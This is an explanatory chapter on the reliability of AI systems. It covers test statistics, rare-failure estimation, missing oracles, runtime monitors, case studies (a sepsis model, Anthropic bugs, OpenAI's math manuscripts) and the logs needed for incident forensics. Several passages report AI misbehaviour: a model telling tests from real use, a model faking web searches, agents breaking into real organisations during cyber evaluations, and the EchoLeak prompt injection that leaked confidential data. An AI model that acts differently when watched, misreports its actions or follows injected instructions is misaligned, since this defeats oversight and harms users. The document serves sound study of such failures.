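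Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, observed that the reliability people require of the most critical software often lies near or beyond the limit of the state of the art. A short calculation shows how little a clean run promises about the future. Suppose that before testing we consider every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After n clean tests, the probability that the next m decisions are also right is

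(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

After 3,000 clean tests, the assistant has about a 50% chance of getting its next 3,000 decisions right, and a 23% chance of getting through its first day of 10,000 requests without an error. To be fairly confident of a billion clean hours, we would need several billion clean hours of evidence, or good reasons to trust the system before testing began.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the rule of three to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND. At the time, about 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in the United States. A fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take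 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.

The argument still applies to current AI. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) states that safety-critical tasks require about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, which Sifakis considers impossible with today's AI components. Demonstrating that rate with a failure-free run would take 300 million hours, or 34,000 years if only one copy of the system were tested. Testing can be worthwhile when the requirements are less extreme. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk.

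### Estimating failures too rare to see

Testers can learn more from each test by sampling more heavily where failures are likely, then weighting the results to match real use. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Suppose 1% of customer messages are about a changed delivery date, and the vendor suspects that these messages cause most of the errors. It runs 1,000 tests and takes half of them from this group. Because the group makes up 50% of the tests but only 1% of real messages, each failure in it counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a failure. If the assistant gets ten of these messages wrong and makes no other errors, the estimated failure rate is 10 × 0.02 / 1,000, or 2 in 10,000. With 1,000 random messages, the vendor would probably have seen no failures.

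Kim and colleagues wrote a program that learns which inputs to concentrate on. They tested three fairly small models on school mathematics problems with varying names and numbers. In the best case, their method needed 156 times fewer model runs than random sampling to estimate the failure rate equally precisely. It could also distinguish between models with similar scores. On one type of problem, two models that both scored above 99.9% had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

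In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied how often a model's random choices lead to a harmful answer to a given request. They altered the model's internal numbers to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from the altered version, and corrected for the difference. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than querying the original model directly. Their direct tests show why such methods are needed. When Llama-3.1-8B always gave its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of the requests.

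Another approach works in stages. If one prompt in ten gets an answer of more than 1,000 words, and one in ten of those prompts gets more than 2,000, then one prompt in a hundred gets more than 2,000. A tester can estimate the probability at each stage by searching near the prompts that passed the previous one, then multiply the results, instead of waiting for one rare event. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to estimate how often models produce excessively long or repetitive answers, with as few as 200 model runs. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea while the model is still writing, by shifting computation to the half-finished answers that seem most likely to go wrong.

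These methods can give wrong estimates without any visible sign. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, warn that some estimators return zero for events that do happen, or are consistently too high or too low. When a rate is too low to measure by direct sampling, there is no independent figure to check the estimate against.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) extrapolates from small test sets to much larger numbers of queries. For each query, the researchers calculated the probability of an unwanted output, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. A model assigns a probability to everything it might write, so researchers with access to these probabilities can measure even tiny ones. The highest probability in a set of queries rises in a regular way as the set grows. If it is 10⁻⁸ among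 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000, the exponent has halved. If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase in queries, the highest probability will be 10⁻² among 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ among 100,000. A developer who saw no failure in 1,000 queries would then have reason to expect one later.

Jones and colleagues fitted this pattern to the ten highest values in test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and predicted the highest value among as many as 90,000. In their experiments on dangerous substances, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the share was 86%. Some of the other forecasts must have been far off, since the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is more dangerous than being too high.

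Jones and colleagues drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI attempted the harder task of forecasting how a new model would behave with real users. They took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, cut them off after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers measured how often the same kinds occurred in real conversations. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

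Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the forecast got the direction right 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high.

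Williams and colleagues also calculated how common an entirely new kind of misbehaviour would have to be for them to find it. They had about 700,000 sampled replies, for which the rule of three gives a bound of 0.0004%. Their own threshold was higher, about 0.003%, because they assumed that reviewers reliably notice only what occurs at least ten times and allowed for ten new kinds of misbehaviour at once. Sampling on this scale would usually miss much rarer failures. One that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million.

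### Tests that differ from real use

The rule of three applies only to the population the tester sampled. If the vendor's 3,000 requests date from before the shop sold furniture, the bound doesn't cover requests to return a sofa.

Even small changes in a request's wording can affect how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to trick the target model. In one case, the most effective rewording raised Llama-3.1-8B's chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. A tester who tried only the original wording would have considered the request safe.

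Outsiders have particular trouble getting realistic tests because developers keep users' conversations private. Williams and colleagues substituted a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts from these chats were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations, so the public chats were worse but still informative. Eshra and colleagues built an artificial distribution of prompts and caution that their probabilities can be used to compare models fairly but not to estimate rates in real use.

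### Failures that come in clusters

Suppose the vendor had only 300 old requests and made 3,000 tests by writing ten versions of each. If the assistant treats all ten versions alike, the vendor has 300 independent results, and the bound is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000.

Language models' failures cluster. Kim and colleagues found that in one type of problem, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's errors occurred when the problem contained the fraction two-sevenths. In one example, it calculated two-sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. For the other two models, a single value accounted for 86% and 81% of the errors in one type of problem.

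The rule of three still holds with clusters of this kind if the tester draws messages at random from real use. But the result is fragile, because the overall failure rate depends on how often a few kinds of input occur. If the assistant fails mainly on changed delivery dates, a postal strike could multiply its failure rate overnight without any change to the software.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the usual calculation assumes a system starts fresh with each task. But an agent that keeps a memory or changes files can carry an error from one task into the next, so a thousand tasks in one long session may provide much less evidence than a thousand separate sessions.

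### Checkers that make mistakes

If the checker catches only a fraction s of the real failures, a clean run of n tests gives a bound of 3/(sn). A clerk who misses half of the wrong refunds therefore doubles the vendor's bound to 1 in 500. False alarms also limit what testing can measure. If the clerk wrongly objects to 1 in 1,000 correct decisions, even a perfect assistant will appear to fail about three times in 3,000 tests.

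SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems, shows how common such mistakes can be. A program checks each solution by running a set of tests. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve, and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. Two strong models can therefore get different scores because of errors in the tests rather than in their solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, so a correct solution may come from memory.

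For open-ended answers, the checker is often another language model. Angell and colleagues list its mistakes as a limitation of their estimates, and add that a sufficiently capable model could produce harmful answers that the checker doesn't recognise as harmful. Running more tests doesn't help with either problem, because the checker makes the same mistakes on the new tests.

### Models that recognise a test

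A model may behave better when something in the input indicates that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own runs and asked it to tell tests from real use. It classified about 99% or more of the conventional test runs as tests, but only about 5% of the real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions.

This experiment measured whether the model could recognise a test when asked, which doesn't show that recognising a test changed its behaviour. But if a model does behave differently when it recognises a test, a test run without failures puts a limit only on the failure rate in conditions the model can recognise as a test. Replaying real conversations reduces the problem, and the model's classifications of replayed conversations were much closer to its classifications of real ones. Convincing replays are harder to make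 for agents, because the tester also has to imitate the files, websites and other tools the agent uses.

### What one failure changes

The vendor claims that the refund assistant fails at most once in 1,000 decisions. After the assistant goes into service, a clerk checks a random sample of its decisions, and the 50th one checked is wrong. This could be bad luck, since even a system that fails once in 1,000 decisions will fail at some point, or the vendor's claim could be false.

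To keep the calculation simple, suppose there are two possibilities. Either the failure rate is 1 in 1,000, or the tests missed an important kind of message and the rate in real use is 1 in 100. Before the assistant went into service, the shop gave the second possibility a 10% chance. The probability of 49 right decisions followed by a wrong one is

0.999⁴⁹ × 0.001 ≈ 0.00095 if the rate is 1 in 1,000

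0.99⁴⁹ × 0.01 ≈ 0.0061 if the rate is 1 in 100.

The observation is 6.4 times as probable under the higher rate. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of 1 to 9 by 6.4, which gives odds of about 0.71 to 1, or a probability of 42%. How much a failure changes depends on how many decisions the clerk checked before finding it:

| What the clerk has found | Probability that the rate is 1 in 100 |
|---|---|
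| Nothing checked yet | 10% |
| First failure at the 50th decision | 42% |
| A second failure at the 100th | 82% |
| First failure only at the 1,000th | 0.01% |

One failure at the 50th decision justifies a closer look but doesn't refute the vendor's claim. A first failure at the 1,000th decision supports the claim, since a system that fails once in 100 decisions would almost certainly have failed earlier.

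The initial 10% is a judgement about how realistic the tests were, and no number of clean tests can replace it. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that people who make a claim about reliability should also state how confident they are in it, and they expect expert judgement to remain part of this. The doubt matters even before anything has gone wrong. With a 10% chance that the rate is 1 in 100, the probability that the next decision is wrong is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0019, nearly twice the vendor's claimed rate.

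If the assistant keeps failing, the shop will want to know what was wrong with the evidence. Chance could explain only a small discrepancy between the test results and the failure rate in use. An assistant that fails once in 500 decisions has about a 1 in 400 chance of passing 3,000 independent, realistic tests. For one that fails once in 100 decisions, the chance is about 1 in 12 trillion, so if it passed, either the tests differed from real use, they weren't independent, or the checker missed failures.

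The vendor can narrow this down by searching the test set for messages like the ones that failed. If it finds none, the sample was unrepresentative. If it finds hundreds and the assistant passed them all, the checker or the test setup may be at fault. Williams and colleagues investigated their own errors in a similar way. They took real conversations between users and GPT-5.4 and had the model answer again, so the choice of conversations could not explain any remaining difference from the real rates. The largest errors remained, which suggested that they came from differences between the replay software and the live product. Without those differences, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

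All of these calculations require knowing how many decisions somebody checked. If the shop's accountant reports a wrong refund after the assistant has made 50,000 decisions, and nobody has checked the rest, the shop can't tell whether the assistant has made one error or 500.

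## Why do some failures go unnoticed?

A wrong refund and a correct one leave the same kind of entry in a shop's books, with an amount, an order number and a date. To notice the wrong one, somebody needs a source for the right answer. Software engineers call such a source an oracle, and the lack of one the oracle problem. Elaine Weyuker described the problem in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982) and pointed out that people often write a program because they don't know the answer.

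Ordinary monitoring software can miss these failures because it records only whether a service responds, how long it takes and whether it returns an error code. When the refund assistant pays a refund on day 47 because it found the old policy page, it responds promptly and returns no error. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), many failures in systems where several agents work together come from breakdowns in specification or coordination that leave no trace in standard monitoring tools.

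### Tasks with better and worse oracles

| Oracle | A task that has it | When the verdict comes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proof checker | Proving a theorem in a formal language | As soon as the check has run | A formal statement that differs from the one people care about |
| A test suite | Writing a program | As soon as the tests have run | Mistakes in cases that no test covers |
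| A later outcome | Predicting which patients will fall seriously ill | Hours to years later | Cases where acting on the prediction changed the outcome |
| An expert's judgement | Writing a proof in ordinary prose | When an expert finds the time | Whatever the expert overlooks |
| None | Advising someone whether to change careers | Never | Any bad advice that sounds sensible |

The refund assistant's work falls into several of these rows. A few lines of code can check a payment against the 30-day rule, but only an experienced clerk can judge whether the customer with the torn coat deserved an exception. And if a refused customer never orders again, the shop won't find out whether the refusal was the reason.

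### Mathematics with and without a checker

An expert can check a mathematical proof by reading it, or a computer can check it if someone writes out every step in the programming language Lean. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. They came from an evaluation in which the model received about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version.

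The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, such as a plus where there should be a minus. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on, as Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* explains. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Lean would normally reject a proof at a false step like this, but in a prose proof the step looks like any other line until someone works through it.

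It isn't clear who noticed the error. Fakti.bg reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts and cites *Scientific American*. Either way, somebody noticed it within a day, but these manuscripts had an unusually large and sceptical audience.

Even experts can't read everything. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and considered seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects errors, possibly serious ones, in some of the proofs that nobody has checked in Lean. A colleague of the mathematician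 Melissa Lee couldn't understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems, so he couldn't judge whether it was correct.

OpenAI had been more cautious before. When it released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, every result came with a Lean certificate. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it acknowledged that such research-level proofs are hard to verify without expert review. Some mathematical answers are much easier to check than to find. For example, anyone can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them together. But the research organisation Epoch AI notes that the vast majority of open problems aren't like this, because they call for a proof of a general statement.

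A successful Lean check also doesn't show that the code proves what the paper says. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, together with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the paper and the Lean proof don't match. Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. The check still shows mathematicians that the code is sound, but someone who has read only the paper can't rely on the check.

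### What people use instead of an oracle

Most AI systems in daily use have no equivalent of Lean. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) points out that their inputs arrive without the correct answers. A monitor therefore has to measure something else that tends to accompany failure.

One such measure is the model's own uncertainty. A classifier usually gives each possible label a probability, and the operator can send a case to a person when the highest probability is below, say, 80%. This works if the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. It doesn't catch mistakes that the model makes confidently. If an assistant has retrieved the old policy page, which clearly allows refunds for 60 days, nothing in that text would lower its confidence. Language models are harder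 to check this way because their probabilities apply to particular words. If a correct answer has five equally good wordings, the model may give each of them a low probability.

Another option is to ask a second model and look into every disagreement, but this misses cases where both models give the same wrong answer. Such cases would be rare if the models' errors were independent: two models that are each wrong in 1% of cases would both be wrong in only 1 case in 10,000. Errors are seldom independent, however. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption on conventional software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Programmers working separately wrote 27 programs to the same specification, and in a million tests the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Similarly,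 two language models that learned from much the same text and read the same outdated policy page will probably agree on the wrong refund.

Operators can also watch for drift, a change in the pattern of inputs or outputs. Suppose the shop's assistant normally approves 60% of its 10,000 daily refund requests. Chance alone makes the number of approvals vary by about 100 either side of 6,000 each day, so a fault that adds 50 wrong approvals a day would be hard to notice in the daily figures. Over 30 days the excess grows to 1,500, while the normal variation grows only to about 540, so a monthly comparison would reveal it. By then the shop has paid 1,500 wrong refunds, and operators can't tell from the total which ones they were. A winter sale could also produce the same rise without any fault. According to *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026), monitoring in hospitals can detect aggregate changes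 in a model's performance but rarely explains a specific clinical failure.

Drift statistics also depend on which quantity the operator tracks. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a study by Pandey in which no standard metric detected more than two of seven ways that agents fail in use. In one case, measured accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five periods while the variety of the system's outputs shrank by a factor of 6.5, so an operator tracking only accuracy would have missed the change.

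Users know things that statistics don't include, such as what they bought and when it arrived. But they complain mainly about mistakes that hurt them, so complaints will reveal wrongful refusals long before wrongful payments. Asking for feedback doesn't fully correct this. A participant in a workshop run by Rao and colleagues said people tend to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy.

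Sometimes the right answer is known only later, and only for some cases. A bank learns within a few years whether a borrower repaid, but it never learns which of the applicants it turned down would have repaid. Its records can therefore reveal bad approvals but not bad refusals. Acting on a prediction can also make it harder to tell whether the prediction was right. If a hospital program warns that a patient is about to deteriorate and the doctors prevent it, the correct warning later looks like a false alarm.

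### A monitor that caught 29 failures out of 31

A runtime monitor checks each output against a fixed rule while the system runs. The payment gate is a simple example. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) built a more elaborate one for a neural network that recognises pedestrians in car camera images. Engineers write the rules in a formal language for describing how measurements change over time, and software translates them into a small program. The rule in this test was that any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres must be detected with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of the frames while it remains within that distance. The monitor used less than 0.1% as much processing time as the network.

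Yang and Wang ran 200 scenes in a driving simulator. Half showed ordinary traffic in clear weather, and the other half added rain, fog, glare from a low sun, or street furniture that hid part of the pedestrian. The network failed the safety requirement in 31 of these 100 difficult scenes without any internal sign of trouble, and the monitor caught 29 of those failures (93.5%). In one scene, a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian and the network's confidence dropped from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames. In another, the sun blinded the camera and a pedestrian disappeared from the network's output for 12 frames.

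The figure comes from a single network in a simulator, and with only 31 failures, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 79% to 99%. It covers only breaches of one requirement, in scenes the researchers designed to cause trouble, so it doesn't show what share of all dangerous perception errors such a monitor would catch on a road.

The monitor missed two failures. In both, the network confidently classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The monitor didn't flag them because its rule covered only objects that the network had classified as pedestrians. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and propose an additional rule, that the network must never label a real pedestrian a "statue". This rule can be checked in a simulator, where the true identity of each object is recorded. A car on a real street relies on the network to identify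 pedestrians, so it would need a second source of information, perhaps a radar or a heat sensor. The monitor could then look for contradictions between the two.

### Rare failures and false alarms

A monitor can catch nearly every failure and still be of little practical use. Suppose a system fails once in 10,000 outputs. Its monitor catches 95% of the failures and raises a false alarm on 1% of the correct outputs. Over a million outputs, this gives

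100 failures × 0.95 = 95 true alarms

999,900 correct outputs × 0.01 = 9,999 false alarms.

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, or fewer than 1 in 100. The false alarms dominate because correct outputs are so much more common than failures. In general, if p is the failure rate, s the share of failures the monitor catches and f the share of correct outputs that set it off, the share of alarms that are real is

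sp / (sp + f(1 − p)).

The refund assistant takes 100 days to make a million decisions. If it had this failure rate and this monitor, a clerk would receive about 101 alarms a day, of which about one would be real. Checking them all would take more than three hours a day, at two minutes each. After a few weeks of false alarms, the clerk may well start dismissing them unread, and the shop would then miss most of the failures its monitor flags.

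Catching every failure instead of 95% would barely change the proportion of real alarms, which would be 100 of 10,099. Reducing false alarms to 0.1% of correct outputs would raise it to nearly 9%. For rare failures, a monitor's false-alarm rate matters much more than the detection rate that its developers usually advertise. Yang and Wang's monitor raised no false alarms in the 100 ordinary scenes. They calculate that this is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%, or 36,000 false alarms in a million similar scenes.

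### The sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, which sells medical records software, supplied hundreds of US hospitals with a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. Wong, Otles and colleagues compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021).

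Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays. At the alert threshold the researchers studied, the model would have raised an alert in 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. About 12% of the alerts were for patients with sepsis. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model scored the patient with sepsis higher 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Epic's own documents had reported 76% to 83% for the same measure.

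Doctors on a ward could hardly have discovered this from their own experience. The model gives no alert for a patient it misses, and if a doctor recognises the sepsis unaided, nobody has a reason to check what the model predicted. The hospital's records contained the outcomes, but a research team had to define sepsis consistently, collect the model's scores and compare them with the outcomes. The findings were published two and a half years after the first of these hospital stays.

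Epic disputed the study, saying it hadn't allowed for the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data first. A further study from Michigan, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran and colleagues, 2024), suggested that the delayed outcome had been a misleading oracle too. The model did well when the researchers counted scores from the entire stay, but little better than guessing when they counted only scores from before the doctors began to suspect sepsis. Some of its apparent skill probably came from the doctors, whose orders for tests and drugs were in the data.

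### Three bugs at Anthropic

In early August 2025, users began to report worse answers from Anthropic's Claude models, but the company couldn't tell these reports from the usual variation in feedback, according to its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, when the reports became more frequent and persistent, and found three separate faults in the software that runs the models.

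The first fault began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine change on 29 August increased the share of requests sent to the wrong servers, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first one, so some users received a series of poor answers while others noticed no problem, and their reports contradicted each other. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began.

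Another fault, introduced on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or caused obvious errors in computer code. Eight days later, Anthropic reversed the change that caused it. Any reader could serve as the oracle for this fault, because a Thai greeting in the middle of an English answer is plainly wrong. Anthropic has since added an automatic test for unexpected characters. A slightly worse answer from the wrong server is harder to test for. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because the same investigation uncovered both faults.

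Anthropic's evaluations didn't capture the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Another reason may be that the effect on test scores was too small to distinguish from chance. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, the model normally gets 80% right, and a request sent to the wrong server is 10 percentage points less likely to get a right answer. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the expected score falls by 0.08 points, while chance alone moves it by about 1.3 points. Even in the worst hour, when 16% of requests went to the wrong server, the expected drop would have been only 1.6 points.

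Privacy rules slowed the investigation further because they limit when engineers may read users' conversations, especially ones users haven't submitted as feedback. Anthropic now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users. Such evaluations could have caught the misdirected requests.

### Break-ins during a test

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that several of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). One model, Mythos 5, had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The earliest of these evaluations dated back to April, at least three months before the public disclosure.

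In such an evaluation, the agent is supposed to break into something, so the test's oracle counts a break-in as a success. A record of the agent's commands may look the same whether the target is a simulation or a company's server. To recognise the failure, somebody has to check who owns the target, and a score for hacking skill doesn't include that information. The owner of the real server can recognise the failure more easily, because any break-in there is wrong. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, reported an attack within days that same month, before OpenAI had established that its own agents were probably behind it.

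### What monitoring lacks

For the NIST report AI 800-4, Rao and colleagues set out to learn what makes monitoring difficult. They held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. One of the main obstacles was the lack of correct answers to compare outputs with. Labels for real cases are often late, expensive or unavailable, and without them operators struggle to tell when a model's performance has declined.

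Practitioners also told Rao and colleagues that they lack trusted standards for what to measure and often don't know what to do when a monitor reports an anomaly. Logs are scattered over many machines. Participants complained that monitoring for incidents depends heavily on news coverage, which favours dramatic failures over a small error repeated 10,000 times. The report lists these difficulties without measuring how common each one is, so we can't use it to estimate what share of operators monitor their systems well.

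The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes documents on the medical devices it authorises. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2024) examined 692 AI devices that the agency approved from 1995 to 2023. Only 9.0% had documents containing a prospective study for post-market surveillance, meaning a plan made in advance to follow how the device performs in use. A manufacturer may monitor a device without mentioning it in these documents, so the figure covers only the plans that outsiders can see.

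Later research found equally little evidence from patients. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh and colleagues looked at every AI device the FDA had authorised up to December 2025. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports that only 2.5% were linked to a registered prospective trial.

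Low rates of reported failure are hard to interpret because an adverse event enters the statistics only if somebody recognises and reports it. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reports of harm or malfunction after approval for 5.2% of AI devices, and recalls for 5.8%, both lower than the rates for comparable devices without AI. AI devices may be safer, or their failures may be harder to recognise. For example, a missed tumour on a scan is harder to attribute to a device than a pump failure is.

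Collections of known incidents have the same limitation. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) found evidence of continuous monitoring in only 9.4% of the AI incidents it examined, though some operators may have had monitoring that left no public trace. Good monitoring might also have stopped other failures before they became incidents, which would keep them out of the collection. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) measured how long each silent failure lasted in a single agent system in daily use. It could include only failures that somebody eventually noticed, so the true duration of the longest ones is unknown.

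## What records show what a system did?

When the shop finally notices the refund from day 47, its bank statement shows only that €84 went to a customer. To find out how the assistant came to send it, someone has to reconstruct its run, meaning everything it received, produced and did between the customer's message and the payment. The main sources are the transcript, which lists the run's messages, actions and any recorded reasoning in order, and the logs of the surrounding software.

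### What the record must contain

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the information investigators need into three groups. Activity logs cover the inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it. System documentation and access cover versions, settings and changes, plus a way to run the system again. Tool information covers the databases, browsers or payment systems the agent used. The table applies these groups to the refund assistant.

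| Record | Group | A question nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model | Activity log | Did the instructions mention the 30-day limit that day? |
| The customer's message | Activity log | Did the customer claim that a manager had agreed? |
| Retrieved text | Activity log | Did the model read the old policy page or the new one? |
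| Outputs | Activity log | What did the assistant promise the customer? |
| Recorded reasoning | Activity log | Which limit did the model mention before it paid? |
| Tool calls and their results | Activity log | Which delivery date did the order system return? |
| Timestamps | Activity log | Did the assistant look up the date before it paid, or afterwards? |
| User and session identifiers | Activity log | Did two payments of €125 go to the same customer? |
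| Model and software versions | System documentation | Was this the version that the vendor had tested? |
| Settings, such as the degree of randomness | System documentation | Could the same message have led to a refusal? |
| Change log | System documentation | What changed between the last right decision and the first wrong one? |
| The tool's state and errors | Tool information | Did the payment system already show a refund for this order? |

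Ezell and colleagues want a separate log for each component. Suppose the search tool returned both policy pages, but the software around the model passed on only the old one. The model's log would contain only the old page, and an investigator with no other record might wrongly blame the search tool.

Operators can't always tell which version of a model they are using, because they request it by name and the provider may change what the name refers to. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a research tool that addresses this by saving both the name it requested and the name the provider reported. The tool also saves the complete text sent to the model before each step, so that researchers don't have to guess it from the final answer.

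A 2025 case shows the limits of investigating a failure without such records. Researchers discovered that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak, and the public advisories describe what happened. But as Ezell and colleagues point out, outsiders can't tell whether the model mistook the hidden instructions for the user's or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. The model's recorded reasoning might help, although this reasoning doesn't always reflect how the model reached its decision.

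*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a rule depends on a field that the log never records, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent obeyed the rule, however many events the log contains. For example, if a rule sets a 30-day limit that starts at delivery, a log without delivery dates can't establish that the agent broke it.

Records of failed attempts are useful too. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and a person approves a reworded version. If the record includes only the email that went out, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the rules from the start or found a way around them.

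Developers usually design logs to find bugs, but the people affected by a decision may need different information. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that a tool history may show that an agent sent a message but not who authorised the recipient or who can retract the message.

### What disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computers collect the most short-lived evidence first, and call this sequence the order of volatility. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, propose an order for AI systems, from the most to the least volatile:

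| | Evidence | What its survival depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accelerator memory: the model's intermediate results on the chips that run it | The chips may overwrite it within a single request, and recovery usually requires tools installed beforehand |
| 2 | The context window: all the text given to the model for one answer | It usually vanishes with the request unless someone logs it |
| 3 | Network traffic and tool calls in transit | Somebody must be capturing them at that moment |
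| 4 | The main memory of the computer running the agent | Investigators can copy it, but current tools interpret AI software's data poorly |
| 5 | Logs of requests and answers | The operator must have switched logging on |
| 6 | The collection of documents the agent searches | It changes whenever someone adds or removes a document |
| 7 | Saved records of the agent's actions, and its memory | The agent's software must have saved them |
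| 8 | The model's weights | They are stable, but only those who hold them can examine them |
| 9 | The training data and their history | They are the most stable, but usually stay with the original developer |

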